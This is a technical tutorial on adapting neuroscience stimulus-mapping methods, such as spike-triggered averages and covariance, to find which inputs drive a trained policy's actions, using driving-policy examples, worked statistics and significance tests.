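# Using stimulus-mapping methods from sensory neuroscience to find what drives learned policies

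## How neuroscientists map what a neuron responds to, and what carries over to a policy

Reverse correlation is a way to find what a system responds to without knowing beforehand what to look for. An experimenter feeds the system random inputs and averages the ones that came just before each occurrence of a chosen response. Neuroscientists have used it on single neurons since the late 1960s, with the spike (the brief electrical pulse a neuron sends to other cells) as the response. The same calculation works on a trained policy, with an action such as braking or turning left in place of the spike. A policy is the function that turns an agent's observations into actions or action probabilities. An observation is what the policy receives at one step, such as a stack of video frames or a list of state variables.

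### Which part of the image makes the car brake?

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive by copying a human. Model A receives a camera image of the windshield and dashboard, and model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both models fit the recorded driving well, but on the road model B brakes for pedestrians, while model A brakes only when the light is already on. The light is therefore an effect of the human's braking but a cause of model A's. The question here is always what makes the policy brake, even if something else made the human brake.

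A good imitation score doesn't show what drives a policy. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier driving study that compared policies with and without access to the car's past positions. The policy with that history predicted held-out human driving better, but on the road it drove little more than half as far as the other policy and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with wide error bars).

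Averaging the recorded frames on which a policy brakes also reveals little about what makes it brake. Suppose each observation consists of two numbers: P is 1 if a pedestrian is ahead, and L is 1 if the dashboard light is on. Both are 0 otherwise. One policy brakes when L is 1, and another brakes when P is 1. Of 100 recorded frames, 80 have neither, 18 have both, one has only the pedestrian (the driver hasn't reacted yet) and one has only the light (the pedestrian has just cleared the road). Over the frames on which each policy brakes, the number it uses averages 1 and the number it ignores averages about 0.95, so the two are hard to tell apart. If separate fair coin flips set P and L instead, the number it uses still averages 1, but the number it ignores averages about 0.5.

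| Inputs | Policy | Average P when braking | Average L when braking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded frames | Brakes on the light | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Recorded frames | Brakes on the pedestrian | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Coin flips | Brakes on the light | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Coin flips | Brakes on the pedestrian | 1.00 | 0.50 |

On the recorded frames the two policies look almost the same. P and L each average 0.19 over all 100 frames, so both are far above their usual level when either policy brakes. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains this in causal terms, with the hazard on the road as a common cause of the expert's braking and the light. Setting each input by an independent coin flip is an intervention that removes this common cause, so the input that a policy ignores falls back to its overall mean of 0.5. This is the main reason for using noise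 instead of footage.

### Receptive fields and the linear-nonlinear model

A visual neuron's receptive field is the region of the scene, and the pattern within it, that affects the neuron's firing. The older way to find it is to show bars or spots and vary one property at a time. *Characterization of Neural Responses with Stochastic Stimuli* (Simoncelli, Paninski and colleagues, 2004) points out two weaknesses of this method. Knowing which bars a neuron prefers isn't enough to predict its response to an arbitrary image, and the experimenter has to guess in advance which properties to vary.

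White noise avoids most of the guessing. It is random input whose components are independent, usually with each value drawn from a Gaussian distribution. On a screen it looks like a flickering checkerboard. Reverse correlation groups the trials by response and averages the stimuli. *On the encoding of natural music in computational models and human brains* explains the name as a reversal of the conventional method, which groups trials by stimulus and averages the responses.

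*A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (Chichilnisky, 2001) gives an example from a macaque's retina. The average image 45 milliseconds before a spike had a bright patch with a weak dark ring around it. The patch was fainter at earlier times, and about 200 milliseconds before the spike there was no visible pattern. The average therefore showed where the cell was sensitive and how long its memory was, meaning how long a stimulus can still affect the response.

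Neuroscientists usually turn such a picture into a prediction with the linear-nonlinear model. The model multiplies each number in the recent stimulus by a fixed weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function that returns a firing rate. This function might, for instance, stay flat below a threshold, then rise and level off. Spikes occur at random at that rate. The weights form a linear filter, which is a precise version of the receptive field. When the stimulus is suitable noise, the average stimulus before a spike is proportional to these weights.

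Applied to a policy, the model would weight the pixels, add them up, convert the sum to a probability of braking, and draw an action. Real policies are deep networks with many nonlinear stages, so this is an approximation, and sometimes a bad one. No single set of pixel weights can describe a policy that brakes for a pedestrian anywhere in the road, because the pedestrian covers different pixels in each position. Using several filters, each with its own pixel weights, may help in that case.

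### From Wiener to artificial networks

The mathematics behind these methods predates their use in neuroscience. In 1958 Norbert Wiener, building on Vito Volterra's work from 1913, described a system's output as a polynomial in its recent inputs: a constant, a weighted sum of the inputs, a weighted sum of the products of pairs of inputs, and so on. The weights are called Wiener kernels. Wiener arranged the terms so that an experimenter can estimate each order separately, using Gaussian white noise as the input.

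De Boer and Kuyper applied the idea to hearing in 1968. According to *Maximally Informative “Stimulus Energies” in the Analysis of Neural Responses*, de Boer wanted to separate the inner ear's filtering of sound from the nonlinear step that generates spikes, the same division that the linear-nonlinear model makes. Marmarelis and Naka analysed a chain of neurons in the retina in 1972.

The full polynomial proved impractical because, according to Chichilnisky, it needs large data sets and its high-order kernels are difficult to interpret. A display of 256 pixels, with three colours and 15 time steps of memory, gives 11,520 input numbers, and the second-order kernel then has about 66 million distinct weights. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues (2006) observe in *Spike-triggered neural characterization* that ordinary features of neurons, such as thresholds and saturation, also take many polynomial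 terms to describe. The linear-nonlinear model instead allows very few filters but leaves the nonlinear function almost unrestricted.

Psychologists applied the same approach to people, sorting stimuli by a person's answer instead of a neuron's spikes. Albert Ahumada worked with tones in noise in the early 1970s, and in 1996 he introduced classification images to vision research with a task in which observers judged whether two lines were out of alignment. A classification image is the average noise on trials with one answer minus the average noise on trials with the other. *Classification images* (Murray, 2011) describes the method as widely used in the study of human vision. *Rats optimally accumulate and discount evidence in a dynamic environment* (2017) reports a similar measure in animals, called a "choice triggered average". The researchers played clicks on a rat's left and right, subtracted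 the expected click rate, and averaged what was left according to the side the rat chose. This is very close to an action-triggered average for an agent.

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied both methods to artificial networks. They fed noise images to image classifiers, averaged the images assigned to each class, and used spike-triggered averaging on units inside the networks. For one network trained on handwritten digits, many of the averages were recognisable as digits. But their networks classified still images, and a classifier's answer doesn't affect the next image it receives.

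### What stands for what

| Recording from a neuron | Testing a policy |
| --- | --- |
| Spike | Chosen action |
| Firing rate | Probability of the action, or its logit |
| Stimulus | Observation |
| Spike-triggered average | Action-triggered average |
| Memory of the neuron | Length of the frame stack, or the recurrent state |
| Influence of one spike on the next | Influence of an action on later observations |

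The logit is the network's raw score for an action, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. It gives a graded value on every trial, including those when the car did not brake. Neuroscientists seldom have such a convenient measure, because a spike either happens or doesn't.

Some policies have simpler memory than any neuron does. An experimenter has to estimate how far back a neuron's memory reaches, but de Haan and colleagues' Atari policies received two consecutive frames, so anything earlier could affect the action only through what those frames showed. A recurrent policy, however, carries an internal state from step to step, so no fixed number of frames is guaranteed to cover everything that influences its next action.

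The linear-nonlinear model also assumes that spikes depend only on the stimulus and not on earlier spikes. Real neurons violate this assumption, and *What causes a neuron to spike?* (Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall, 2003) identifies the interaction between spikes as the main difficulty in interpreting a spike-triggered average. A policy without recurrence satisfies the assumption exactly if the experimenter chooses every observation. Once the agent acts in a world, the assumption fails again because the agent's actions affect its later observations. For example, braking changes the next image and turns on a dashboard light.

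Unlike a single neuron, a policy chooses among several actions whose probabilities sum to one. Noise that lowers the logit for "accelerate" therefore raises the probability of "brake" even if the brake logit stays the same. As a result, a brake-triggered average can include features that affect only the accelerate logit. Comparing it with an average of the noise weighted by the brake logit would help separate these features from the ones that affect the brake logit.

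### What is easier and what is harder

Researchers can run many more trials on a policy than on a neuron. Neuroscientists can record from a cell only for a limited time, and its behaviour has to stay stable throughout. Borji and Lin ran a million small colour images through a large network in about two minutes on one graphics processor.

The observations can be large too. Four stacked greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels come to 28,224 numbers. Simoncelli and colleagues say that the accuracy of a filter estimate grows with the ratio of spikes to stimulus dimensions, and one of their simulated neurons fired 4,500 times for 48 dimensions, about 94 spikes each. Matching that ratio on the stacked frames would take some 2.6 million braking trials. If the policy brakes on a tenth of the noise images, that makes 26 million trials, or roughly an hour at Borji and Lin's speed and longer with bigger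 inputs. (The estimate is crude, because accuracy also depends on how strongly the noise moves the response.)

Sparse coverage of the stimulus space is probably a bigger problem than computing time. *A Simple Reverse Correlation Scheme for the Identification of Visual Neurons* (Ringach, Sapiro and Shapley, 1996) describes the space of white-noise stimuli as huge and only sparsely covered in limited time. Independent pixels almost never form anything like a pedestrian. This matters less for neurons, since many of them seem to depend on only a few directions in the stimulus space, as *Spike-triggered covariance* notes. We would have to check in each case whether the same is true of a policy's decision to brake.

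Having the network itself on the computer brings other advantages. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher on artificial networks, notes that recordings have no noise, synapses don't fatigue, and the experimenter can return to exactly the same neurons, unchanged. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that most artificial networks also have no internal noise. An experimenter can therefore replay one noise image with a single patch altered and attribute any change in the logits to that patch. The 2021 essay also mentions work in which researchers disabled features inside a game-playing agent, which made it blind to one kind of enemy but left its other skills intact.

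Access to the weights also provides gradients, which measure how fast a logit changes as each pixel changes. Many saliency maps start from gradients and score each part of an observation by its estimated importance to the network's output. Gradients are exact and take little compute, but each one describes the policy at a single observation. A noise average summarises the policy's behaviour over a range of inputs and requires only the inputs and the chosen actions.

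### Prediction, influence and mechanism

"What drives the braking?" can mean at least three things, and a map that is correct for one meaning may be wrong or uninformative for the others.

It can mean asking what predicts braking. In the recorded frames above, the dashboard light predicts braking very well for both policies, including the one that doesn't use the light. That may be enough to forecast the car's behaviour in similar traffic.

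Asking what drives the braking can mean asking what would change it. That is the light for one policy and the pedestrian for the other, and only intervening on the inputs can reliably distinguish the two. Adding noise is one such intervention, but the results hold for the noisy images and may not hold on an ordinary street. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the policy actually uses, as opposed to how plausible it looks to people. A map that highlights the pedestrian would look plausible even for the policy that depends on the light. Lindsay quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that the pleasure of understanding is "often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding".

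Asking what drives a policy can also mean asking how the network computes its decision. Suppose a map puts all its weight on the dashboard light. The network might detect the light and brake directly, or it might use the light to work out that the car is already slowing and brake because of that. Both networks could produce the same map. Telling them apart requires analyzing the internal units, and Lindsay proposes judging such an analysis by whether it correctly predicts the result of a new experiment, such as disabling the units that supposedly represent slowing.

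## Computing the average input behind an action

An action-triggered average is easy to compute, but it is harder to choose what to count as the response and to determine whether the resulting map could have arisen by chance.

### Which output to use as the response

The closest counterpart to a spike is the action the agent samples from its action probabilities. An experimenter can record it by running the policy, without access to the network's internals. Sampling adds some error. An experimenter who can read the probabilities can avoid it by weighting each input by the probability that the agent brakes in response. Both methods approach the same average as the data accumulate.

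If an agent always takes its most probable action, that action is the natural response to use. But noise may never trigger some actions. When Borji and Lin ran their million noise images through classifiers with 1,000 classes each, one network assigned no images to 564 of the classes, and two others put all the images into a single class. A policy might likewise accelerate on every noise image, leaving no images to average for braking.

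The brake logit still varies from image to image in that case, but a single logit is partly arbitrary. Networks usually convert logits into probabilities with a softmax, a formula that depends only on the differences between them. If a bright sky raises every logit by 2, the probabilities stay the same, yet the sky appears in the brake logit's map. Subtracting the accelerate logit from the brake logit removes any change they share. The result is the logarithm of the odds of braking versus accelerating, so its map shows what favours braking over accelerating. This difference is probably the best choice for most questions about decisions, provided the logits are accessible.

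Many agents also compute a value estimate, a forecast of the total reward to come. Using it as the response shows which inputs raise the forecast. This may be useful to know, but some agents use the forecast only during training, not to choose actions. Other agents compute a separate value for each action and take the one with the highest value. These values can replace the logits, and again the difference between two of them is more informative than either alone.

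The choice may matter less with enough data. Borji and Lin also tried weighting the noise images by their digit classifier's confidence, and keeping only those it classified with high confidence. Neither changed the averages much.

### The procedure

1. Draw random inputs with independent Gaussian components of equal variance. If the policy receives a stack of frames, draw a new stack each time.
2. Run the policy on each input and record the response.
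3. Average the inputs on which the policy chose the action.
4. Subtract the average of all the inputs.
5. Test whether the result is larger than chance would produce.
6. Treat the result as a filter: multiply each input by it, component by component, and add up the products. Sort the inputs into bins by this filter output, and calculate how often the action occurred in each bin.
7. Use the filter and the binned curve to predict the responses to new inputs.

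Steps 3 and 4 amount to the formula

$$a = \frac{\sum_i r_i x_i}{\sum_i r_i} - \bar{x}$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th input written as a list of numbers, $r_i$ is 1 if the policy chose the action and 0 if it did not, and $\bar{x}$ is the mean of all the inputs. The first term is the spike-triggered average in the form that Chichilnisky gives.

Subtracting $\bar{x}$ helps even if the noise has a mean of zero by design, because the mean of any finite sample is slightly off zero. The triggering inputs share part of that deviation, so the subtraction cancels some of the error. It halves the error variance in the directions that the policy ignores for an action that occurs on half of the inputs, but makes little difference for a rare action.

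Logits can be negative and may sum to zero, so dividing by their sum makes no sense. For a logit, or for a continuous action such as a steering angle, the experimenter instead averages the product $(r_i - \bar{r})(x_i - \bar{x})$ over all inputs. When each response is 0 or 1, this gives the same map as before, multiplied by the overall frequency of the action.

### Why the average recovers the weights

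Suppose the linear-nonlinear model holds, so that the probability of the action is $f(w \cdot x)$, where $w$ is the model's list of weights, $w \cdot x$ is the weighted sum, and $f$ is the nonlinear function. Using only symmetry, Chichilnisky proved that the average input behind the action is then proportional to $w$.

With enough data, the average approaches a sum over all possible inputs, in which each input counts in proportion to how often the experimenter shows it multiplied by how often the policy responds to it with the action. Any input $x$ can be split into a part along $w$ and a part $u$ at right angles to $w$, and it has a mirror image with $-u$ in place of $u$. The two inputs have the same length, so they are equally common if the noise has no preferred direction. They also have the same weighted sum, so the policy takes the action equally often on both. They therefore count equally,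 and $u$ and $-u$ cancel, leaving only the parts along $w$. This holds for every input, so the whole sum points along $w$.

The proof requires spherically symmetric noise, meaning that all inputs of the same length are equally probable. Gaussian noise with independent components of equal variance meets this condition. Paninski (2003) proved in *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques* that for any input distribution without this symmetry, some $f$ makes the average converge to the wrong answer.

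The other condition is that $f$ must shift the mean. If the policy is as likely to brake at $-w \cdot x$ as at $w \cdot x$, the average is zero however strongly the input affects the braking. Otherwise, $f$ can have any shape, including a sudden jump from 0 to 1, so the method also works for a policy that brakes whenever a weighted sum crosses a threshold.

The average determines only the direction of $w$. Chichilnisky points out that doubling all the weights and halving the sensitivity of $f$ leaves the predictions unchanged. A pixel with a value of 0.2 in the map has twice the weight of a pixel with a value of 0.1, but the overall size of the map does not measure the size of the weights.

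### A steering policy with three inputs

A simple example is a policy that steers a car using three numbers: how far the car is to the right of its lane, how far its heading points to the right, and the fuel level. Each is scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weights are $w = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$, so the fuel level has no influence. The policy turns left with probability $\Phi(w \cdot x)$, where $x$ is the vector of scaled inputs and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero.

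The experimenter sets all three numbers with independent standard Gaussian noise. Let $g$ stand for the weighted sum $w \cdot x$. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so $g$ also has a standard normal distribution, and the policy turns left half the time. The average of $g$ on left turns is

$$\frac{E[g\,\Phi(g)]}{E[\Phi(g)]} = \frac{0.282}{0.5} = 0.564$$

The numerator comes from an identity for Gaussian noise, which also connects these maps to gradients. *Single neuron computation* states the identity for any number of inputs. For a single input with variance 1, the average of input times response equals the average slope of the response. The slope of $\Phi$ is the normal density, whose average over $g$ is $1/(2\sqrt{\pi})$, or about 0.282.

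The average input given "left" is therefore $0.564w$, or about $(0.451, 0.339, 0)$. The first two entries have the same ratio as the true weights, and the fuel entry is zero because the policy turns left equally often with a full tank and an empty one.

If the policy always took its more probable action, it would turn left whenever $g$ was above zero. The average would then be $0.798w$, or about $(0.638, 0.479, 0)$. The weights are the same as before, and the map is longer only because the choice is now deterministic. This is a reason not to compare the lengths of maps from different policies, or from different actions of the same policy.

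### How many inputs it takes

These are the values for unlimited data. In a finite sample the fuel level won't average exactly zero, and the estimated filter will point in a slightly wrong direction. Paninski derived the typical size of this error for Gaussian noise:

$$\text{angle} \approx \frac{\sigma}{m}\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{n}}$$

The angle is in radians. $d$ is the number of input dimensions, $n$ is the number of events (inputs on which the action occurred), and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. $m$ measures how strongly the noise moves the action. It is the average output of the true filter on the triggering inputs, with the filter scaled to length 1. In the steering example, $m$ is 0.564, so 500 left turns give an error of about 6 degrees. Subtracting the sample mean lowers the error to about 4.5 degrees. Halving the error takes four times as many events.

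Schwartz and colleagues report that in experiments in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, a good description of a neuron usually took at least 100 spikes per dimension. The table applies this rule of thumb to a policy that takes the action on 5% of the noise inputs.

| Inputs varied | Dimensions | Events needed | Inputs needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 state variables | 20 | 2,000 | 40,000 |
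| Four frames divided into 12 by 12 blocks | 576 | 57,600 | 1.15 million |
| Four frames of 84 by 84 pixels | 28,224 | 2.8 million | 56 million |

The last figure is about twice the earlier estimate of 26 million for the same frames, mostly because the action is rarer here. The state variables would take seconds on an ordinary computer. Giving all the pixels in a block the same noise value lowers the figure, as the middle row shows, but produces a coarser map. Simoncelli and colleagues add that very small pixels also weaken the effective contrast reaching a neuron, which lowers its firing rate. Something similar may happen in a network whose early layers average over neighbouring pixels.

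The rule is rough because it leaves out $m$. With many dimensions, 100 events per dimension and an $m$ of 0.564, the error is about 10 degrees. If the noise hardly affects the policy and $m$ is only 0.1, the random part of the map is as large as the real part with the same number of events, and the error is about 45 degrees. A policy that acts only when $g$ is in its top 5% has a larger $m$, about 2.06, and needs about a seventh as many events as one that acts whenever $g$ is above zero.

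Nobody knows $m$ in advance, so Schwartz and colleagues recommend a pilot experiment. They resample the pilot data with replacement 1,000 times, recompute the filter each time, and measure how far the results scatter around their mean. They then use the square-root law to forecast the error for a larger data set.

An average can become recognisable with far fewer samples than it needs to be accurate. Borji and Lin's averages began to look like digits after 10,000 noise images of 784 pixels each. That is about 1,000 images per digit, or little more than one image per pixel, and most digits had fewer because the network classified most of the noise as an 8. A viewer can make out a broad stroke by combining many neighbouring pixels, even when each pixel's value is mostly error. A map of this quality might suggest that the policy depends on the lower half of the screen, but the values of individual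 pixels would be unreliable.

The choice of response also affects how many inputs are needed. In the steering example, weighting the inputs by the probability of turning left, rather than by the sampled action, cuts that number to a third.

Regression can reduce the number further. Paninski (2013), in *Statistical analysis of neural data*, shows that the triggered average is one part of the ordinary least-squares solution. The other part corrects for correlations between the input components, which arise by chance in a finite sample even when the noise is independent. If a logit were exactly a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, regression would recover the weights perfectly from 28,225 stacks of frames, one more than the number of pixels. Real logits also have a nonlinear part that acts as noise in the fit, so the actual reduction is smaller. The calculation also involves a matrix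 with about 800 million entries.

### Telling a real average from a chance one

Averaging always produces a picture, even when the responses have nothing to do with the inputs. Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the informational value of classification images*, warn that researchers can easily convince themselves that they see something in that picture. In their field, social psychology, participants choose between noisy faces and the experimenter averages the noise from the chosen ones. Asking independent raters to judge the result doesn't solve the problem, because raters may also see features in pure noise.

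Their test uses the length of the average, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. A participant who chooses consistently selects similar noise patterns, so the average is longer than it would be for random choices. The researchers simulate 10,000 participants who choose at random between the same images, and compare the real length with the simulated ones.

They tried the test on simulated observers whose task was to choose the brighter of two images in each of 1,000 trials. When every choice was random, the test gave a false alarm in 4.8% of cases, close to the intended 5%. It detected a signal 97.5% of the time when 62.5% of the choices were random, but only 56% of the time when 75% were random and 11% when 87.5% were. A negative result after 1,000 trials is therefore weak evidence that there is no signal.

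For a policy that receives a new, independent input on every trial, the simplest version is to shuffle the recorded responses across the inputs and recompute the average, repeating this about 1,000 times. Shuffling keeps the same inputs and number of actions, and breaks only the link between each input and its response. In the steering example with 1,000 inputs, about 5% of the shuffled averages would have a length above 0.09, compared with about 0.56 for the real average.

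Schwartz and colleagues instead shift the whole spike train in time by a random amount relative to the stimulus and recompute the average, again 1,000 times. They do this rather than shuffle freely because a neuron usually receives one continuous stream of stimuli and its spikes are not independent of one another. The shift separates the spikes from the stimuli that caused them but preserves the timing among the spikes. The same method should be used for a policy that receives a continuous noise video, since consecutive stacks share frames and the policy may repeat an action for several steps. Shuffling would break up these runs and could set the threshold for significance too low.

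A significant length shows that the input affects the action somewhere, but not where. Testing each of 28,224 pixels separately at the 5% level would produce about 1,400 false alarms. It is safer to record the largest absolute value in each shuffled map. If a pixel's absolute value in the real map exceeds that maximum in 95% of the shuffled maps, it is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the number of pixels. This test also helps when the policy depends on something small, such as a dashboard light, which might add too little to the total length to stand out.

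### Fitting the nonlinear function

The filter shows which inputs count and in what proportion. To predict how often the policy acts, the experimenter also needs $f$.

Each input now has a single filter output, and $f$ is the frequency of the action at each value of that output. In the steering example, with the filter scaled to length 1, the policy turns left on about 16% of the inputs with outputs near $-1$, 50% of those near 0, and 84% of those near 1. Plotting these percentages against the filter output traces the curve $\Phi$ without assuming its shape in advance.

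This works only because the filter reduces the input to one number. Simoncelli and colleagues simulated a neuron with 48 stimulus dimensions. Dividing each dimension into two bins would create about 280 trillion combinations, far too many to sample. After reducing each stimulus to its filter output, they could estimate the curve from 20,000 stimuli and 950 spikes.

Chichilnisky advises that estimating the filter and the curve from separate recordings is sometimes important. Each triggering input is part of the average, which inflates the filter's output for that input. If a policy acts at random and the experimenter collects as many events as the input has dimensions, the outputs for the triggering inputs lie about one standard deviation above the rest. The curve then rises steeply even though the policy ignores its input. With 100 events per dimension, the shift is only a tenth of a standard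 deviation. New inputs are easy to generate when the subject is a policy, so there is no good reason to reuse the old ones.

The bins should be narrow enough to show the shape of the curve and wide enough to contain a fair number of inputs. Paninski's 2013 notes describe a smoother alternative, a moving average whose window widens where data are scarce. For retinal cells, Chichilnisky fitted a scaled version of $\Phi$ with three parameters: the maximum firing rate, the sensitivity to the filter output, and a baseline that sets the rate when the stimulus has no net effect. A strongly negative baseline indicates a threshold that the stimulus must overcome. All three parameters are easy to interpret for a policy if the probability of the action replaces the firing rate.

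If a policy chooses between two actions with a softmax, part of $f$ is known in advance, because each action's probability is a logistic function (an S-shaped curve much like $\Phi$) of the difference between the two logits. Any departure from that shape in the binned curve must therefore come from the earlier layers or from error in the filter.

Agents can produce very regular curves of this kind. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents judged the direction of moving dots, and a logistic function of motion strength fit their accuracy almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$). But the researchers there knew the relevant quantity and controlled it directly. A filter estimated from pixel noise may capture that quantity only partly, in which case the curve is flatter than the policy's true dependence on it.

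### Predicting responses to new inputs

A model with thousands of weights can fit the data it was fitted to well and still be wrong. Paninski's 2013 notes give an example with 50 noisy samples from a signal made up of waves with frequencies of up to 5 hertz. Allowing higher frequencies in the model always improved the fit to the samples, but above 5 hertz the predictions for new points got worse because the model was fitting the noise. The last step is therefore to predict responses to inputs that were not used to estimate the filter or the curve.

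Chichilnisky's test on retinal cells is a good example to follow. He estimated the filter and the curve from one noise sequence, then played a different sequence many times. For one cell, the resulting model predicted the spike counts on a new trial about as well as the average of nine earlier repeats of the same sequence did, with errors of 0.384 and 0.382 spikes per time bin. For a second cell, the model did as well as about ten repeats, but a larger number of repeats gave a smaller error (0.465, against 0.499 for the model).

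Neuroscientists need the repeats because no model can predict the random variation in a neuron's responses. A policy's logits normally have no such variation, so a model could in principle predict them perfectly, and any error comes from the model. If the action is a random draw, the best possible model's performance can be calculated from the network's own probabilities.

Borji and Lin's results show why looking at the averages cannot replace this step. They used the averages as templates, assigning each real test digit to the average it matched best. The averages from their convolutional network, many of which looked like digits, classified 25.8% of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.2% for the network itself and 10% for guessing. The averages from a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, did not look like digits but reached 47.6%. The regression's actual weights reached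 83.8% when used as templates. Competition among ten classes and the uneven number of noise images per class may explain part of the gap. This is a harsher test than predicting the response to more noise, because the scores measure agreement with the true labels rather than with the models' own answers, and real digits are very different from noise.

For a policy, a convenient score is the share of the variance in the logit difference that the model predicts on new noise. If it is 90%, a single set of weights describes the policy well on this kind of input. If it is 10% and more data don't raise it, the average may still accurately estimate the policy's linear dependence on each pixel, but one weighted sum cannot express most of what drives the decision.

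## Finding features that the average misses

The triggered average is blank when a policy responds the same way to an input and its opposite. Suppose a car brakes for any pedestrian who stands out from the road, whether in dark clothes on pale concrete or pale clothes on dark tarmac. Relative to the background, these two patterns have opposite pixel values. Noise contains both equally often, so they cancel, and the brake-triggered average is blank even though the pedestrian's outline controls the braking.

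Neuroscientists met this problem in V1. A simple cell there responds to a bright bar or a dark one, but not both, in a precise place. A complex cell responds to both, and the exact position matters less. The bright and dark bars that make it fire cancel out, so its spike-triggered average is flat, as Rust, Schwartz and colleagues explain in *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields* (2005). For a model unit of this kind, *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.061 between the average and the unit's true filter, and 0.989 for a filter recovered from the covariance of the same stimuli.

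With a policy, researchers can quickly check for this problem by running it on a set of noise inputs, then on the same inputs with every sign reversed. The average depends only on how the two responses in each pair differ, so if they are nearly always the same, the average will show little no matter how much data goes into it.

### Two policies with a blank average

A braking policy might receive a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers as input and brake when $|x_1|$ exceeds 1. It would brake on about 32% of inputs. Half of these have $x_1$ above 1 and half have it below $-1$, so their average is zero. But $x_1$ is more spread out among them, with a variance of 2.53 compared with 1 among all inputs. Every other component still has a variance of 1.

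A same-sign policy acts when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both positive or both negative. The average input when it acts is also zero, and the variances of $x_1$ and $x_2$ stay at 1, so looking at each input separately reveals nothing. But the product $x_1x_2$ averages 0.64 when the policy acts and 0 overall, so the variance rises to 1.64 along the sum, $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and falls to 0.36 along the difference, $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt{2}$.

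### Spike-triggered covariance

Spike-triggered covariance (STC) finds such directions without any hint of where to look. It starts from the covariance matrix of the triggering inputs:

$$\hat C = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^{\mathsf T}$$

The sum runs over the $N$ inputs on which the policy took the action, and $\mu$ is their mean. Each entry of the matrix is the covariance of two input components, with the variances on the diagonal. For any unit vector $u$, the variance of the triggering inputs along $u$ is $u^{\mathsf T}\hat C u$.

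The next step is to compute the matrix's eigenvectors. These are directions at right angles to one another, and each has an eigenvalue equal to the variance along it. The one with the largest eigenvalue is the direction of greatest variance, and the one with the smallest is the direction of least variance. For the same-sign policy the matrix is

$$\hat C = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.64\\ 0.64 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

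and its eigenvectors are the sum and the difference, with eigenvalues of 1.64 and 0.36. If the mean doesn't shift along a direction, a raised eigenvalue usually indicates that large values of either sign favour the action, and a lowered one that large values of either sign prevent it.

With Gaussian noise, an input's components along orthogonal directions are independent. If the action depends on only a few directions, the inputs that trigger it still have a variance of 1 along all directions orthogonal to those. With enough data, any eigenvalue of the triggering inputs' covariance matrix that differs from 1 therefore corresponds to a direction that affects the action.

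The triggered average needed only spherically symmetric noise, but this argument requires Gaussian noise. Suppose the braking policy has three inputs, and the experimenter draws them evenly from the surface of a sphere of radius $\sqrt{3}$. Each input still has a variance of 1, and the noise is spherically symmetric. But a large $x_1$ now leaves less room for $x_2$ and $x_3$ to vary. Among the inputs that trigger braking, the variance of $x_2$ and $x_3$ drops to 0.54, so an experimenter using STC would wrongly conclude that they affect the braking, when the policy ignores them. The error shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Noise with only two values per pixel can also produce false filters.

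Gaussian noise can still be used when its components are correlated. In that case, Schwartz and colleagues look for directions in which the ratio of the variance of the triggering stimuli to the variance of all stimuli is unusually high or low.

STC can also miss directions. If a policy acts when $x_1x_2x_3$ is positive, the inputs that trigger the action have the same mean and variance in every direction as the full set of inputs, so neither the average nor STC finds anything. Schwartz and colleagues regard such cases as possible in theory but note that most known nonlinearities in neurons change the mean or the variance. Nobody has shown that this also holds for trained policies.

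### Testing the eigenvalues

With finite data, the eigenvalues scatter around 1 even if the policy acts at random. Random-matrix theory gives their approximate range as $(1\pm\sqrt{d/N})^2$ for $d$ dimensions and $N$ events. At 100 events per dimension, the rule of thumb from V1, the range is about 0.81 to 1.21. The braking policy's eigenvalue of 2.53 would be well outside this range, but an eigenvalue of 1.1 could be due to chance.

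Schwartz and colleagues use a nested test to decide how many directions are real. For a policy that receives independent inputs, the test works as follows.

1. Shuffle the responses across the inputs 1,000 times. Each time, recompute the covariance matrix and keep its largest and smallest eigenvalues.
2. Find the range that contains 95% of the largest values, and the corresponding range for the smallest.
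3. If the real largest and smallest eigenvalues fall within these ranges, stop.
4. Otherwise, accept the direction whose eigenvalue lies furthest outside, remove it from all the inputs, and start again.

The test must be repeated because the extreme values expected by chance depend on how many dimensions remain. In one example, it rejected the hypotheses of zero and two real directions and accepted the hypothesis of four.

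### Simulated and recorded cells

Schwartz and colleagues tried the method on model neurons with 48 stimulus dimensions. Their complex cell sets its firing rate by summing the squared outputs of two filters. With 50,000 stimuli and 4,298 spikes, the average showed no structure, but two eigenvalues were well above the rest. If the two filters are equally strong and at right angles, the variance along each should double, while chance eigenvalues would stay between about 0.80 and 1.22.

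The two eigenvectors spanned the same plane as the model's filters. Within that plane, the researchers could estimate the nonlinear function by binning the two filter outputs on a grid.

Another simulation included divisive gain control, in which some features reduce the response to others. The firing rate rose with the squared output of one filter when that output was positive, and was divided by the squared outputs of two other filters. The simulation used 250,000 stimuli and produced 30,444 spikes. The average recovered the first filter, and two lowered eigenvalues revealed the plane spanned by the two suppressive filters. A driving policy might behave like this if strong contrast anywhere in the scene weakened its response to a pedestrian. The brake-triggered average would show the pedestrian but not the suppression.

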